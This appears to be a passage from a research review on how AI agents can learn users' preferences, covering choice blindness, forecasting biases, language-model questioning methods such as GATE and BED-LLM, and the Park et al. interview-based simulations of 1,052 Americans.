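All of these experiments rely on participants to report the swaps they notice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice a swap but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. The swapped picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before participants had to explain why they had chosen it. They reported 56% of the swaps. After being told about the manipulation, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when they had not reported the swap.

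Some participants stayed silent because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. Of the ten who never said anything, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* also reports signs of detection in people who did not say they had noticed, though it describes that detection as unconscious.

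Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to report, but their second experiment gives that conclusion less support. It used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and colleagues had, and its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils still widened, but some part of the visual system may have registered a mismatch the person was not aware of. Both experiments also made swaps easier to notice than the original study had, with eight per person and a long look at each result. Some of the 87% in the original study probably noticed and said nothing, but we cannot determine how many from these experiments.

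An agent is left with the same wrong record whether users miss its mistakes or notice them but hesitate to say so. Wu makes the same point about annotation. If users hesitate, it will help to tell them that the agent sometimes gets things wrong and give them an easy way to correct it. If they miss the mistakes, the agent has to show them the original options again.

### Predicting feelings and actions

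Affective forecasting means predicting one's own future feelings. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, which they call the impact bias. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university decided whether to give them a permanent post. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professors predicted about 5.9 if they succeeded and 3.4 if they failed, a difference of 2.5 points. Former assistant professors whose decision had come in the previous five years rated their happiness at about 5.2 if they had succeeded and 4.7 if they had failed, a difference of about half a point. The two groups were different people, so some of the discrepancy may come from who agreed to take part, but later studies that followed the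 same people also found overestimates.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that much of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask the questions. People asked to predict their happiness after an election tend to predict how they will feel about the result, but weeks later researchers ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. In Levine's studies of an election and an exam grade, people predicted their feelings about the event quite accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that the bias also appears in studies whose questions can't be misunderstood this way.

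Whoever is right about the size of the bias, the two questions are different, and an agent should decide which one it needs answered. Ana may be right that a middle seat will annoy her whenever she thinks about it but wrong that it will spoil the trip, since she will spend most of the trip thinking about other things. If the agent is deciding whether to spend $40 of her money to avoid the seat, the second question is more relevant.

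People are also unreliable at predicting what they will do. In *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002), Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies, many of them about health, and found a correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. Differences in intention therefore accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared). In the studies that reported enough detail, nearly half of the people who intended to do something did not do it, while few people did something they had not intended to. An agent should therefore give more weight to "I won't use the hotel gym" than to "I will".

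Intentions and behaviour might correlate only because past habits shape both. Webb and Sheeran addressed this in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so intentions do affect behaviour, but behaviour changes less than intentions do. An agent that plans around Ana's good intentions will often plan for someone slightly more disciplined than she is. She might want that, if she hopes that a hotel with a gym will get her to exercise, so the agent has to ask her about it separately.

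### When asking changes the preference

Asking people for reasons may also change their preferences. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings correlated 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who gave no reasons. Wilson and Schooler argued that people who analyse their reasons give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words.

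A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues measured satisfaction instead of agreement with experts, which is a questionable standard for what someone should enjoy eating. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained what they liked and disliked about the posters were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Interviewing Ana about her reasons just before she picks a hotel could lead her to choose one that is easy to defend, such as the one with the best reviews, over the one she would enjoy most.

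Making a choice can change preferences too. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, women rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them all again. Their ratings of the chosen product rose and their ratings of the rejected one fell. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana's settled liking for two hotels is 6 and 4 out of 10, but she happens to rate both 5 at first. She chooses the first hotel because she likes it more. If she then rates them 6 and 4, the chosen hotel has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, but only because her second ratings were more accurate.

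Later experiments controlled for this, for example by having some people give both sets of ratings before they chose. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), a meta-analysis of such experiments, still found an effect. Choice blindness provides a further test, because Chen and Risen's explanation predicts higher ratings for the option someone really chose. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people instead rejected an outcome they wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action, and this mistaken rejection changed their later preferences. If Ana accepts an agent's mistaken account of her preferences, they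 could therefore shift partway toward it.

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should treat this influence as something to govern, since they cannot eliminate it. In their framework, which they call constructive alignment, an AI system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set someone's momentary wants against their longer-term goals and values.
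- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

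They define each of the first four mathematically. For bounded influence, they compare the preferences a person would be expected to have at time *t* with the AI system and under some baseline, such as minimal intervention:

Δ(t) = distance between expected preferences with the system and under the baseline

The system must keep Δ(t) below one limit at every step and its sum over all steps below another. Suppose an agent shows Ana mostly expensive hotels, and after a year she feels uncomfortable in the modest ones she used to like. She might approve of every booking in hindsight, because the agent has also changed the standard she judges them by. Checking for reflective endorsement would not detect this, but a limit on total influence could.

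The limit would be difficult to apply because nobody can observe which hotels Ana would have liked without the agent. A developer would have to estimate this, perhaps from similar users who had a different agent or none. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right one in education. They present the framework as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. Developers can use some of its advice without settling these questions. For example, an agent that is unsure whether Ana will like a hotel can book a refundable room.

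### Choosing the questions

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task. They argued that reports are less reliable when people have to recall their thoughts after a delay, or when the interviewer asks about causes they never attended to. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had asked questions that their participants could not have answered, since a shopper who saw the stockings in one order had no way to know what she would have chosen in another. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed a task, but asking them to explain what they were doing changed their performance.

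This suggests that an agent should show Ana two real flights and ask her to think aloud while she decides. If she says "that's a short connection", the agent learns that she looked at the connection, but not how much it mattered to her. Her choice is also evidence of what she prefers. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions that people wrote for an AI agent with choices the same people made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the written instructions did, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. People also often picked the less accurate method when asked which worked better, so an agent should not rely on Ana to decide how it learns about her.

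An agent can still usefully ask "Why did you choose that?" if it treats the answer as a hypothesis. If Ana says that she took the nonstop to avoid missing a connection, the agent can later offer her a one-stop flight with a four-hour layover. If she turns that down, the risk of missing a connection was probably not her main reason. It is often better to ask about past behavior than about future plans. Instead of asking Ana whether she will use the gym, the agent can ask, "How many of your last five trips included a workout?" She may misremember, but the agent can sometimes check her answer. For something she has never done, such as taking a night train, the agent has little choice but to ask for a forecast. It should then ask about specific parts of the experience, such as sharing a compartment, and make the first booking a short one.

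Confirmation questions need the most care, because saying yes takes no effort and the agent may treat the answer as settled. The agent can show Ana the two flights again, without marking the one it predicts she prefers, and ask her to choose instead of asking her to approve a summary. If her choice differs from its record, the agent can point out the difference and ask her which is right, without asking her to defend either.

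## Language models that choose their own questions

A language model can write each question during the conversation, based on what the user has said so far, rather than follow a fixed questionnaire. If Ana mentions her bad knee, the model can ask about seats. Whether this makes the agent's picture of her preferences more accurate depends on which questions it asks and what it concludes from the answers.

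### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested a method they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They start from the difficulty of writing good instructions. Someone who tells a news app that they enjoy tennis articles might want tournament reports or advice on their own serve, and may not realise that the app can't tell which. Li and colleagues sort the ways of teaching a model what someone wants by two features:

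| | The user labels examples | The user answers in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | Supervised learning | A written prompt |
| Interactive | Active learning | GATE |

The study tested three forms of questioning. In one, the model invented examples for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In another, it asked yes/no questions, such as whether the user liked reading about health and wellness. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the user had and why they enjoyed them. Letting the model chat freely had worked badly in early trials because it repeated itself or lost track of the task.

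Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged a set of test cases. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and later predicted each participant's judgments from the transcript.

| Domain | What the model had to predict | Test cases | Open-ended questions compared with a written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Whether the person would want to read an article | 16 | Significantly better |
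| Moral reasoning | Whether the person would accept stealing a loaf of bread in a given situation | 28 | No significant difference |
| Email validation | Whether a string looked to the person like a valid email address | 54 | Significantly better |

For the written prompt, participants had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in a paragraph. In the news domain, Li and colleagues also had people label real articles, either picked at random or taken in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles. Open-ended questions did better than both labeling methods. Neither method used people's earlier answers to pick the next article, so these results give little evidence of how GATE would compare with a form of active learning that does.

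To score a method, Li and colleagues had the model estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each test case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if the person said no. After each minute of conversation, they measured how far the average score had risen above the score with no information about the person, then took the area under the resulting curve. A method therefore did better if it reached the same score sooner. Most of GATE's advantage came from learning faster. When they compared only the final scores, after five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but many of the differences were no longer significant.

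The score rewards overconfidence. Suppose the true chance that Ana will like an article is 70%. A model that reports 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that reports 1 scores 0.70. A model could therefore improve its score by reporting more extreme probabilities, without learning anything more about her. Li and colleagues also checked how well the probabilities separated the cases people accepted from those they rejected, which extra confidence alone would not improve. The pattern was similar, but the gains were more variable and smaller, particularly for open-ended questions.

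All three forms of GATE improved on the no-information baseline in all three domains, although in the email domain only the improvement from invented examples was significant. Li and colleagues did not report a baseline that predicts the most common answer to each test case. They did measure how evenly participants split on each case, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 for an even split. The average was 0.77, which is the value for a question that about 78% of people answer the same way. Predicting the most common answer might therefore have been hard to beat, and the experiment does not show whether five minutes of questions would have done better.

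Participants' ratings of their own paragraphs may help explain the moral result. Before seeing the test cases, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 for news and 5.4 for morals. Afterwards, the ratings fell to 3.9 and 4.8. People apparently found it easier to state their view on stealing bread than to list everything they like to read, so questions could add less in the moral domain. However, with about 30 people per method, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The first version of the paper, from 2023, described the elicited responses as "often more informative" than prompts or labels, and the final version states explicitly that GATE only matched existing methods in the moral domain.

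In the email domain, written prompts led to slightly worse predictions than no information. This may be chance, but some participants had misdescribed their views. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Questions can produce misleading answers too. Another participant answered "no" when the model asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol, and then accepted "user@domain.edu". The participant may have meant only that a period was not required. GPT-4 predicted the acceptance correctly, but the newer GPT-4o, given the same transcript, predicted a rejection. With GPT-4o as the predictor, open-ended questions were still the best method for news but fell behind in the email domain.

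Li and colleagues repeated part of the news experiment with Mixtral, one of the best open models in early 2024, and found it about as good as GPT-4. However, it tended to stay on one subject. After a user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user finally suggested talking about running, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in "post-apocalyptic scenarios". An interview like this can reveal very little about a user's preferences even if every question responds to the user's answers.

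### The value of a question

GPT-4 chose its questions because the prompt told it to ask the most informative one, without calculating how informative any of them was. Statisticians have a way to do the calculation. It starts with a prior, p(θ), which gives the probability of each possible preference θ before the agent asks anything. It also needs a likelihood, p(y | θ), which is the probability that someone with preference θ would give answer y. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the agent's updated belief:

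p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the overall probability of the answer, averaged over the possible preferences. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce this uncertainty on average:

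EIG = H(θ) − average over answers of H(θ | y)

Suppose an agent knows that Ana cares mainly about either price or comfort, and considers each equally likely. It can ask one of two questions:

| | "Do you like good value?" | "Did you pay extra for a direct flight last time?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if she cares about price | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of yes if she cares about comfort | 0.7 | 0.8 |
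| Belief after yes | Price, 0.56 | Comfort, 0.80 |
| Belief after no | Comfort, 0.75 | Price, 0.80 |
| Expected information gain | 0.05 bits | 0.28 bits |

The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking about the direct flight reduces this to 0.72 bits whichever answer Ana gives, a gain of 0.28 bits. If she says "no" to the question about good value, 0.81 bits remain. But there is an 80% chance she will say "yes", which leaves 0.99 bits, so the average gain is only 0.05 bits. Nearly everyone likes good value, so learning that Ana does too barely distinguishes her from other travellers.

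The same quantity can be written another way, which is often easier to compute:

EIG = H(y) − average over preferences of H(y | θ)

Expected information gain is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew what the user wanted. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) explains why the second term matters with the example of an agent that wants to learn someone's taste in films but asks about ice cream. The first term is large because the agent has little idea what the person will say. But knowing every film the person liked wouldn't help it predict the answer, so the second term is just as large and the expected information gain is zero. An agent that considered only the first term would still ask about ice cream.

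Information gain doesn't account for whether an answer would change the agent's decision. If the nonstop and the one-stop cost the same, Ana would presumably take the nonstop whether she cared about price or comfort, so the agent could book it without asking. An agent can allow for this by calculating how much each question would improve its choice of flight, but it then needs some estimate of how bad each mistake would be.

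### When the agent is wrong about the answers

These calculations are only as good as the likelihoods, and the wording of a question can change them, as the experiments on framing effects showed. Suppose the agent asks, "Did you treat yourself to a direct flight last time, as experienced travellers do?" The flattery raises the chance that a price-minded person says yes from 0.2 to 0.6, and leaves the comfort-minded person's at 0.8. The correct belief after a yes is

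0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57

in favour of comfort. An agent that still uses the old likelihoods will believe 0.80. The reworded question is worth only 0.03 bits, less than the one about good value, but the agent will go on treating it as worth 0.28.

Asking more questions makes this worse if they all have the same fault. Suppose Ana says yes to three such questions, and her answers are independent given what she wants. The agent multiplies the odds in favour of comfort by 4 each time and reaches a probability of 0.98. The correct factor is 4/3, which gives 0.70. None of her answers is surprising under the agent's model, so the answers alone don't reveal the error. The agent could find it by comparing its predictions with what Ana later books.

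Language models bring a further problem, because they don't reliably update their beliefs in this way. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, when asked to guess what a person had in mind, often suggested things that earlier answers had ruled out, and became too confident too soon. Their method has the language model supply the parts and an ordinary program do the arithmetic:

1. The model lists varied hypotheses about the target, and the program discards any that make an earlier answer too unlikely.
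2. The model suggests several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each hypothesis and question, the model estimates the probability of each answer.
4. The program calculates the expected information gain and asks the best question.

In games of 20 Questions, with a second language model answering, GPT-4o identified the animal 45% of the time when simply told to ask informative questions and 93% of the time with the full method. When the model picked the best question from the list by its own judgment instead of the calculation, it succeeded 70% of the time. When the program did the calculation but kept hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, the success rate fell to 25%. Keeping track of what the answers had ruled out therefore mattered more than choosing good questions.

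Preferences are harder to identify than animals because questions about taste seldom have clear answers. Choudhury and colleagues also had their method ask five questions about films and then recommend ten. Language models playing 200 written profiles acted as the users and rated the recommendations. The method still did better than simple prompting, but by a smaller margin than with animals. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than prompting, as the ice cream example would suggest. The first step might also work less well with real users, since one careless answer could lead the method to discard the correct description of them.

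In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), a statistical model picks two options to compare and a language model puts the comparison into words. In a test on recommending articles, this system did better than either component alone. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the questions it had asked that led to better responses. After two rounds of training, a judge preferred its responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. A language model again played the user.

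Such training may not generalise well. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate a program that maximises information gain in puzzles, and found that the skill did not carry over to a kind of puzzle left out of training. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only at the end of the conversation, settled into a fixed routine. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it asked every user the same questions. Another model varied its questions but cycled through generic ones about people's background and how they liked to learn, and matched only 20% to 26% of their preferences. Adapting to the user helped when the questioner had first learned which preferences tend to go together, so that it could infer others from one answer.

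### Adaptive and fixed questions

An interviewer that can react to each answer will do at least as well as one with a fixed list if its assumptions about people are right. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) tested what happens when those assumptions are wrong. They took descriptions of 2,058 real Americans from Twin-2K-500 and had GPT-5-mini estimate how each would answer 91 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as family, religion and politics. Their program treated each new person as one of these 2,058 characters and updated the probability of each one after every answer. The aim was to predict the person's answers to five held-out questions.

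The adaptive version chose each question to reduce uncertainty about those five as much as possible, given the answers so far. The fixed version used the same criterion to pick one list in advance for everyone. Wang, Wu and Zeevi scored both by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the person's actual answer. Unlike the score used for GATE, log loss does not reward overconfidence. Lower is better, and giving each of the four options equal probability scores 1.386.

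| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 86 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people, adaptive | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Real people, fixed | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| Simulated people, adaptive | 1.089 | 1.068 | 1.055 | 1.043 | 1.026 | 1.006 |
| Simulated people, fixed | 1.104 | 1.094 | 1.080 | 1.074 | 1.057 | 1.006 |

The simulated people were drawn from the 2,058 characters, so the program's assumptions about them were correct, and adaptive questions did better than the fixed list until no questions were left. With 17,692 real people, adaptive questions did better after five and ten questions, but the fixed list did better after 15. The proposed explanation is that the adaptive program settles too early on characters who only roughly resemble the person, then chooses questions to distinguish among them, a mistake a fixed list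 can't make. All the differences are small. The best result for real people, 0.977, corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.38 for the correct answer, compared with 0.35 for the worst result.

The 20 best questions on the fixed list also gave better predictions than all 86, so further answers made the program's beliefs less accurate. Accuracy fell much more when Wang, Wu and Zeevi replaced the estimated probabilities with near-certain ones, giving each character one expected answer and a 10% chance of any other. As with the flattering question, but on a larger scale, answers then made predictions worse: log loss with the fixed list rose from 1.03 after five questions to 1.47 after all 86, which is worse than guessing evenly.

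This experiment used answers people had already given to a survey, so it could not show whether adaptive questions keep people interested or bring up subjects nobody thought to put on the list. So far, experiments with live interviews have not found that adaptive questions improve accuracy. Su, Liu and Hu found adaptive follow-up questions no better than fixed ones for predicting answers to dilemmas, and they cite a comparison by Yuting Deng and colleagues that found the same for marketing ratings.

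Adaptive questions did best when the agent could ask only a few, which may be all it can ask in practice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) used them to learn how 26 respondents thought donor hearts should be allocated. Estimating a person's values to the chosen precision took about 40 questions on average. Those who gave up did so after about eight, and the researchers removed them from the study. Ana probably wouldn't answer 40 questions to have an agent book her flight.

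### Showing a proposal

An agent can also learn by proposing something and seeing how the user reacts. This suits people who can't list everything they care about but can tell when a proposal is wrong. Ana may not mention arrival times until she sees a flight that lands at midnight.

In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) studied this using a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco, where officials wanted to change school start times. An agent had to assign each of ten schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played 436 parents, principals and other stakeholders. Each had a hidden formula that scored a schedule on when their own school started, how many students started at the same time, and how much start times changed across the district. The stakeholders could check how well a proposed schedule suited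 them, but had to respond in ordinary language, for example by saying early mornings were hard for families.

| What the stakeholder could do | Average score (best possible is 1) | Reached a best possible schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent kept its default schedule | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| Send one message | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Send one message, with instructions to share everything relevant | 0.75 | 26.3% |
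| Hold a conversation about successive proposals | 0.93 | 65.1% |

Drossman and colleagues conclude that the stakeholders discovered their preferences through the conversation, since asking them to share everything at the start closed only a small part of the gap. But the stakeholders were language models that had their scoring formulas from the beginning, and they may have left things out of a single message because their instructions told them to talk like ordinary people. The experiment shows that proposals can draw out preferences that someone has not stated. Better evidence on whether people form new preferences this way comes from the real project in San Francisco, where Arthur Delarue and colleagues found that people often learned which trade-offs they would accept only after seeing a concrete schedule.

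More attempts may also explain part of the improvement. Conversations averaged about six and a half turns, and Drossman and colleagues counted the best schedule that came up at any point. An agent that showed Ana six sensible flights would be more likely to include a good one even if it ignored everything she said. But extra attempts alone were not enough. A general-purpose agent without background information or special tools averaged almost nine turns and found a best possible schedule only 31.4% of the time. These experiments used GPT-4.1. With the newer GPT-5, the general-purpose agent improved to 44.7%, while the specialised one stayed about the same at 63.3%.

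Among stakeholders who spoke vaguely, success was also higher for those who could tell which parts of a schedule fell short (69.7%) than for those who could tell only whether it was the best they could get (44.0%). An agent can help a user who only knows that something feels wrong by changing one thing at a time. If Ana rejects the 6:10 nonstop at $540 and accepts the 11:00 one-stop at $420, the reason could be the price or the early start. Showing her an 11:00 nonstop at $540 next would help the agent tell which.

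A user's reaction to a proposal is useful only if the agent describes the proposal correctly. Some versions of the agent in Drossman and colleagues' experiment had to read the raw output of the scheduling software. They occasionally misread it, so the stakeholder gave feedback on a schedule that the software had not produced. Similarly, if an agent leaves out a $60 baggage fee, Ana might accept a flight at $420 that she would reject at $480. The agent should show the full price and conditions when it makes a proposal, and ask again if they change before it books.

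## Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

An interviewer can ask about a person's whole life rather than one decision, and a language model can then predict what the person would say on subjects the interview didn't cover. The best-known test of this approach, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), drew attention for reporting that AI agents could predict people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. Park and colleagues revised the study twice in 2026, removing some of the test questions, correcting errors and switching to a newer language model, so the results differ between versions.

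### The interview and the tests

In the summer of 2024, a survey firm recruited American adults to match the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each had a spoken interview of about two hours with an AI interviewer called Isabella, which used a shortened script from the American Voices Project, an academic study that interviews Americans about their lives. Participants had about ten minutes to tell their life story, then answered questions about family, work, neighbourhood, the police, politics, race, health, religion and money. Park and colleagues chose a script written by other researchers so that they could not tailor it to their tests.

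Within the time limit for each of the 99 scripted questions, GPT-4o decided after every answer whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. For example, it moved on when someone gave their profession as dentist, but could ask about favourite trails when someone said they had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire. It asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview, and each participant's answers totalled 6,491 words on average.

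Participants then took four sets of tests:

- 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and opinions, along with six numerical ones
- a 44-item questionnaire measuring the "Big Five" personality traits
- five economic games played for real money
- five psychology experiments

Two weeks later, the participants took all the tests again, without a second interview. The final sample is the 1,052 people who completed both rounds, 72% of those the firm had invited back.

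To predict someone's answers, Park and colleagues put the whole transcript in GPT-4o's prompt. They added notes on the person that the model had written in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist or a demographer. The model then wrote out why the person might choose each option before it picked one. The November 2026 version uses Claude Opus 5.5 with a much simpler prompt, because the notes and the written reasoning no longer improved accuracy.

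### Where the 85% comes from

In the 2024 version, the agents picked the participant's actual answer to 68.85% of the GSS questions. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 81.25% of the time. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised accuracy:

0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85

The agents were wrong on almost a third of the questions, though summaries of the study sometimes call this result 85% accuracy. For comparison, the 2024 version reported a normalised accuracy of 0.71 for agents that knew only demographic facts, and a raw accuracy of 27% for random guessing, which Park and colleagues later corrected to 35%.

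The majority baseline is harder to beat. It is right 59.3% of the time on the 150 questions that the November version scores. Participants' own consistency on those questions is 79.5%, so the baseline's normalised accuracy is about 0.75. GPT-4o scored lower than that when it had only demographic facts.

| What the model had | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology, party, race, gender and age | 56.2% | 60.4% |
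| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

With the interview, GPT-4o closed 31% of the gap between the majority baseline and people's own consistency. Opus 5.5 closed 50%, or 67% when it also had survey answers. These gains are substantial, but much less impressive than the 85% figure suggests.

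The newer model, Opus 5.5, improved about as much when given demographic facts as when given interviews, so interviews kept their lead of about nine points. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to predict Americans' answers better in general, without getting much more information from each interview.

The agents learned to tell people apart. Park and colleagues compared the agents' answers with those of an empty persona, the same model with no facts about the person. For 200 participants, agents with both interviews and survey answers agreed with the participant 73% of the time and with the empty persona 64% of the time. Agents with only demographic facts agreed more often with the empty persona (75%) than with the participant (61%).

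### Questions the interview had already answered

One objection to the 2024 result is that the interview and the test overlapped. Both the interview and the GSS included questions about party, religion, education, marital status and whether the person was born in the United States. An agent can answer these questions by finding the answers in the transcript, which is useful but isn't prediction.

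Park and colleagues responded by checking all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions. A language model flagged near-duplicates, and people reviewed its decisions and looked for any it had missed. The team then dropped 27 GSS questions and published the revised results in April 2026 as *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. Normalised accuracy was 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both and 74% for demographics. The duplicates had therefore raised the headline figure only slightly. With Opus 5.5, raw accuracy falls from 72.4% on all 177 questions to 69.4% without the duplicates.

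The 74% figure was a mistake. Contrary to the paper's description, those agents had received answers to about 18 background questions but not the person's age, party or ideology. With the facts the paper described, the figure is 71%.

Some overlap remains after duplicate questions are removed, because people mention many things in two hours. Someone asked about their health may say they are too disabled to work, which answers a later question about employment. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and look for answers to the 150 remaining questions. It found 10.5% of the answers stated in the transcripts and a reasonable basis for inferring another 31%. On the other questions, agents given interviews were still five points more accurate than agents given demographic facts.

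How much the interview helped depended on the kind of question. These are the accuracies with Opus 5.5:

| Kind of question | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviours (35) | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness (18) | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
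| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |

The interview raised accuracy by 15 points for facts and 21 for self-descriptions, but by only four or five for attitudes. Participants had given the answers to almost a third of the factual questions in their interviews, but to hardly any of the attitude questions. The demographic facts also included ideology and party, which already reveal a good deal about someone's political views. The study is therefore evidence that a long interview about someone's life improves predictions of their opinions, but by less than the overall accuracy suggests.

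Even with an interview, the agents relied too much on political ideology. Across 92 attitude questions, participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.26 with their ideology, while the agents' predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the ideology the agents attributed to each person. An agent may therefore predict the views of a typical conservative or liberal well but misjudge someone whose views don't fit either pattern.

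The personality results need a similar qualification. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and participants' actual traits was 0.77 with interviews and 0.60 with demographics. With Opus 5.5, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.73, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the test themselves. But these correlations are calculated within each person, so they can be high partly because the model knows what the average person is like. Across people, the correlation was 0.56 with interviews, compared with 0.86 for the retest. On the five-point scale, predictions from interviews were off by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.65 when the average score was predicted for everyone.

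### Why surveys caught up with interviews

The 2024 version found interviews clearly better than survey data. In the revisions the two are about equal, probably because of a change in which survey answers the agents could see.

Suppose an agent has to predict how much confidence someone has in banks. The GSS also asks about confidence in Congress, the press and other institutions. In 2024, the survey agents received none of the answers from the same block of questions. In the revisions, they received all of them except the answer they had to predict. Park and colleagues tried both rules with GPT-4o on 100 participants:

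| What the agent had | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, without the whole block | 60.2% | 0.77 |
| Survey answers, without the target question only | 64.3% | 0.82 |
| The interview | 64.0% | 0.81 |

Neither rule makes the comparison entirely fair. Removing the block leaves the survey agent with little information on the subject, while the interview may still have touched on it. Leaving the block in gives the survey agent answers to very similar questions in the same format. The results suggest that accuracy depends more on how closely the agent's information relates to the question than on whether it came from an interview or a survey. Park and colleagues similarly advise against using an interview about fashion to predict how someone will exercise.

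The timing of the survey may also have helped the survey agents a little. They saw answers from the same round as the answers they had to predict, so a participant's passing mood could have affected both. When Park and colleagues scored Opus 5.5 against the answers from two weeks later, survey agents lost 1.6 points and interview agents lost 0.9, which put interviews slightly ahead. The later answers matter more for an agent that has to act next month.

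Using both interviews and surveys raised accuracy by about three points over either alone. Interviews helped more with people's work and background, and surveys more with their attitudes. This suggests an agent should combine an open conversation with a few direct questions about the decision it has to make.

### How much of the interview was needed

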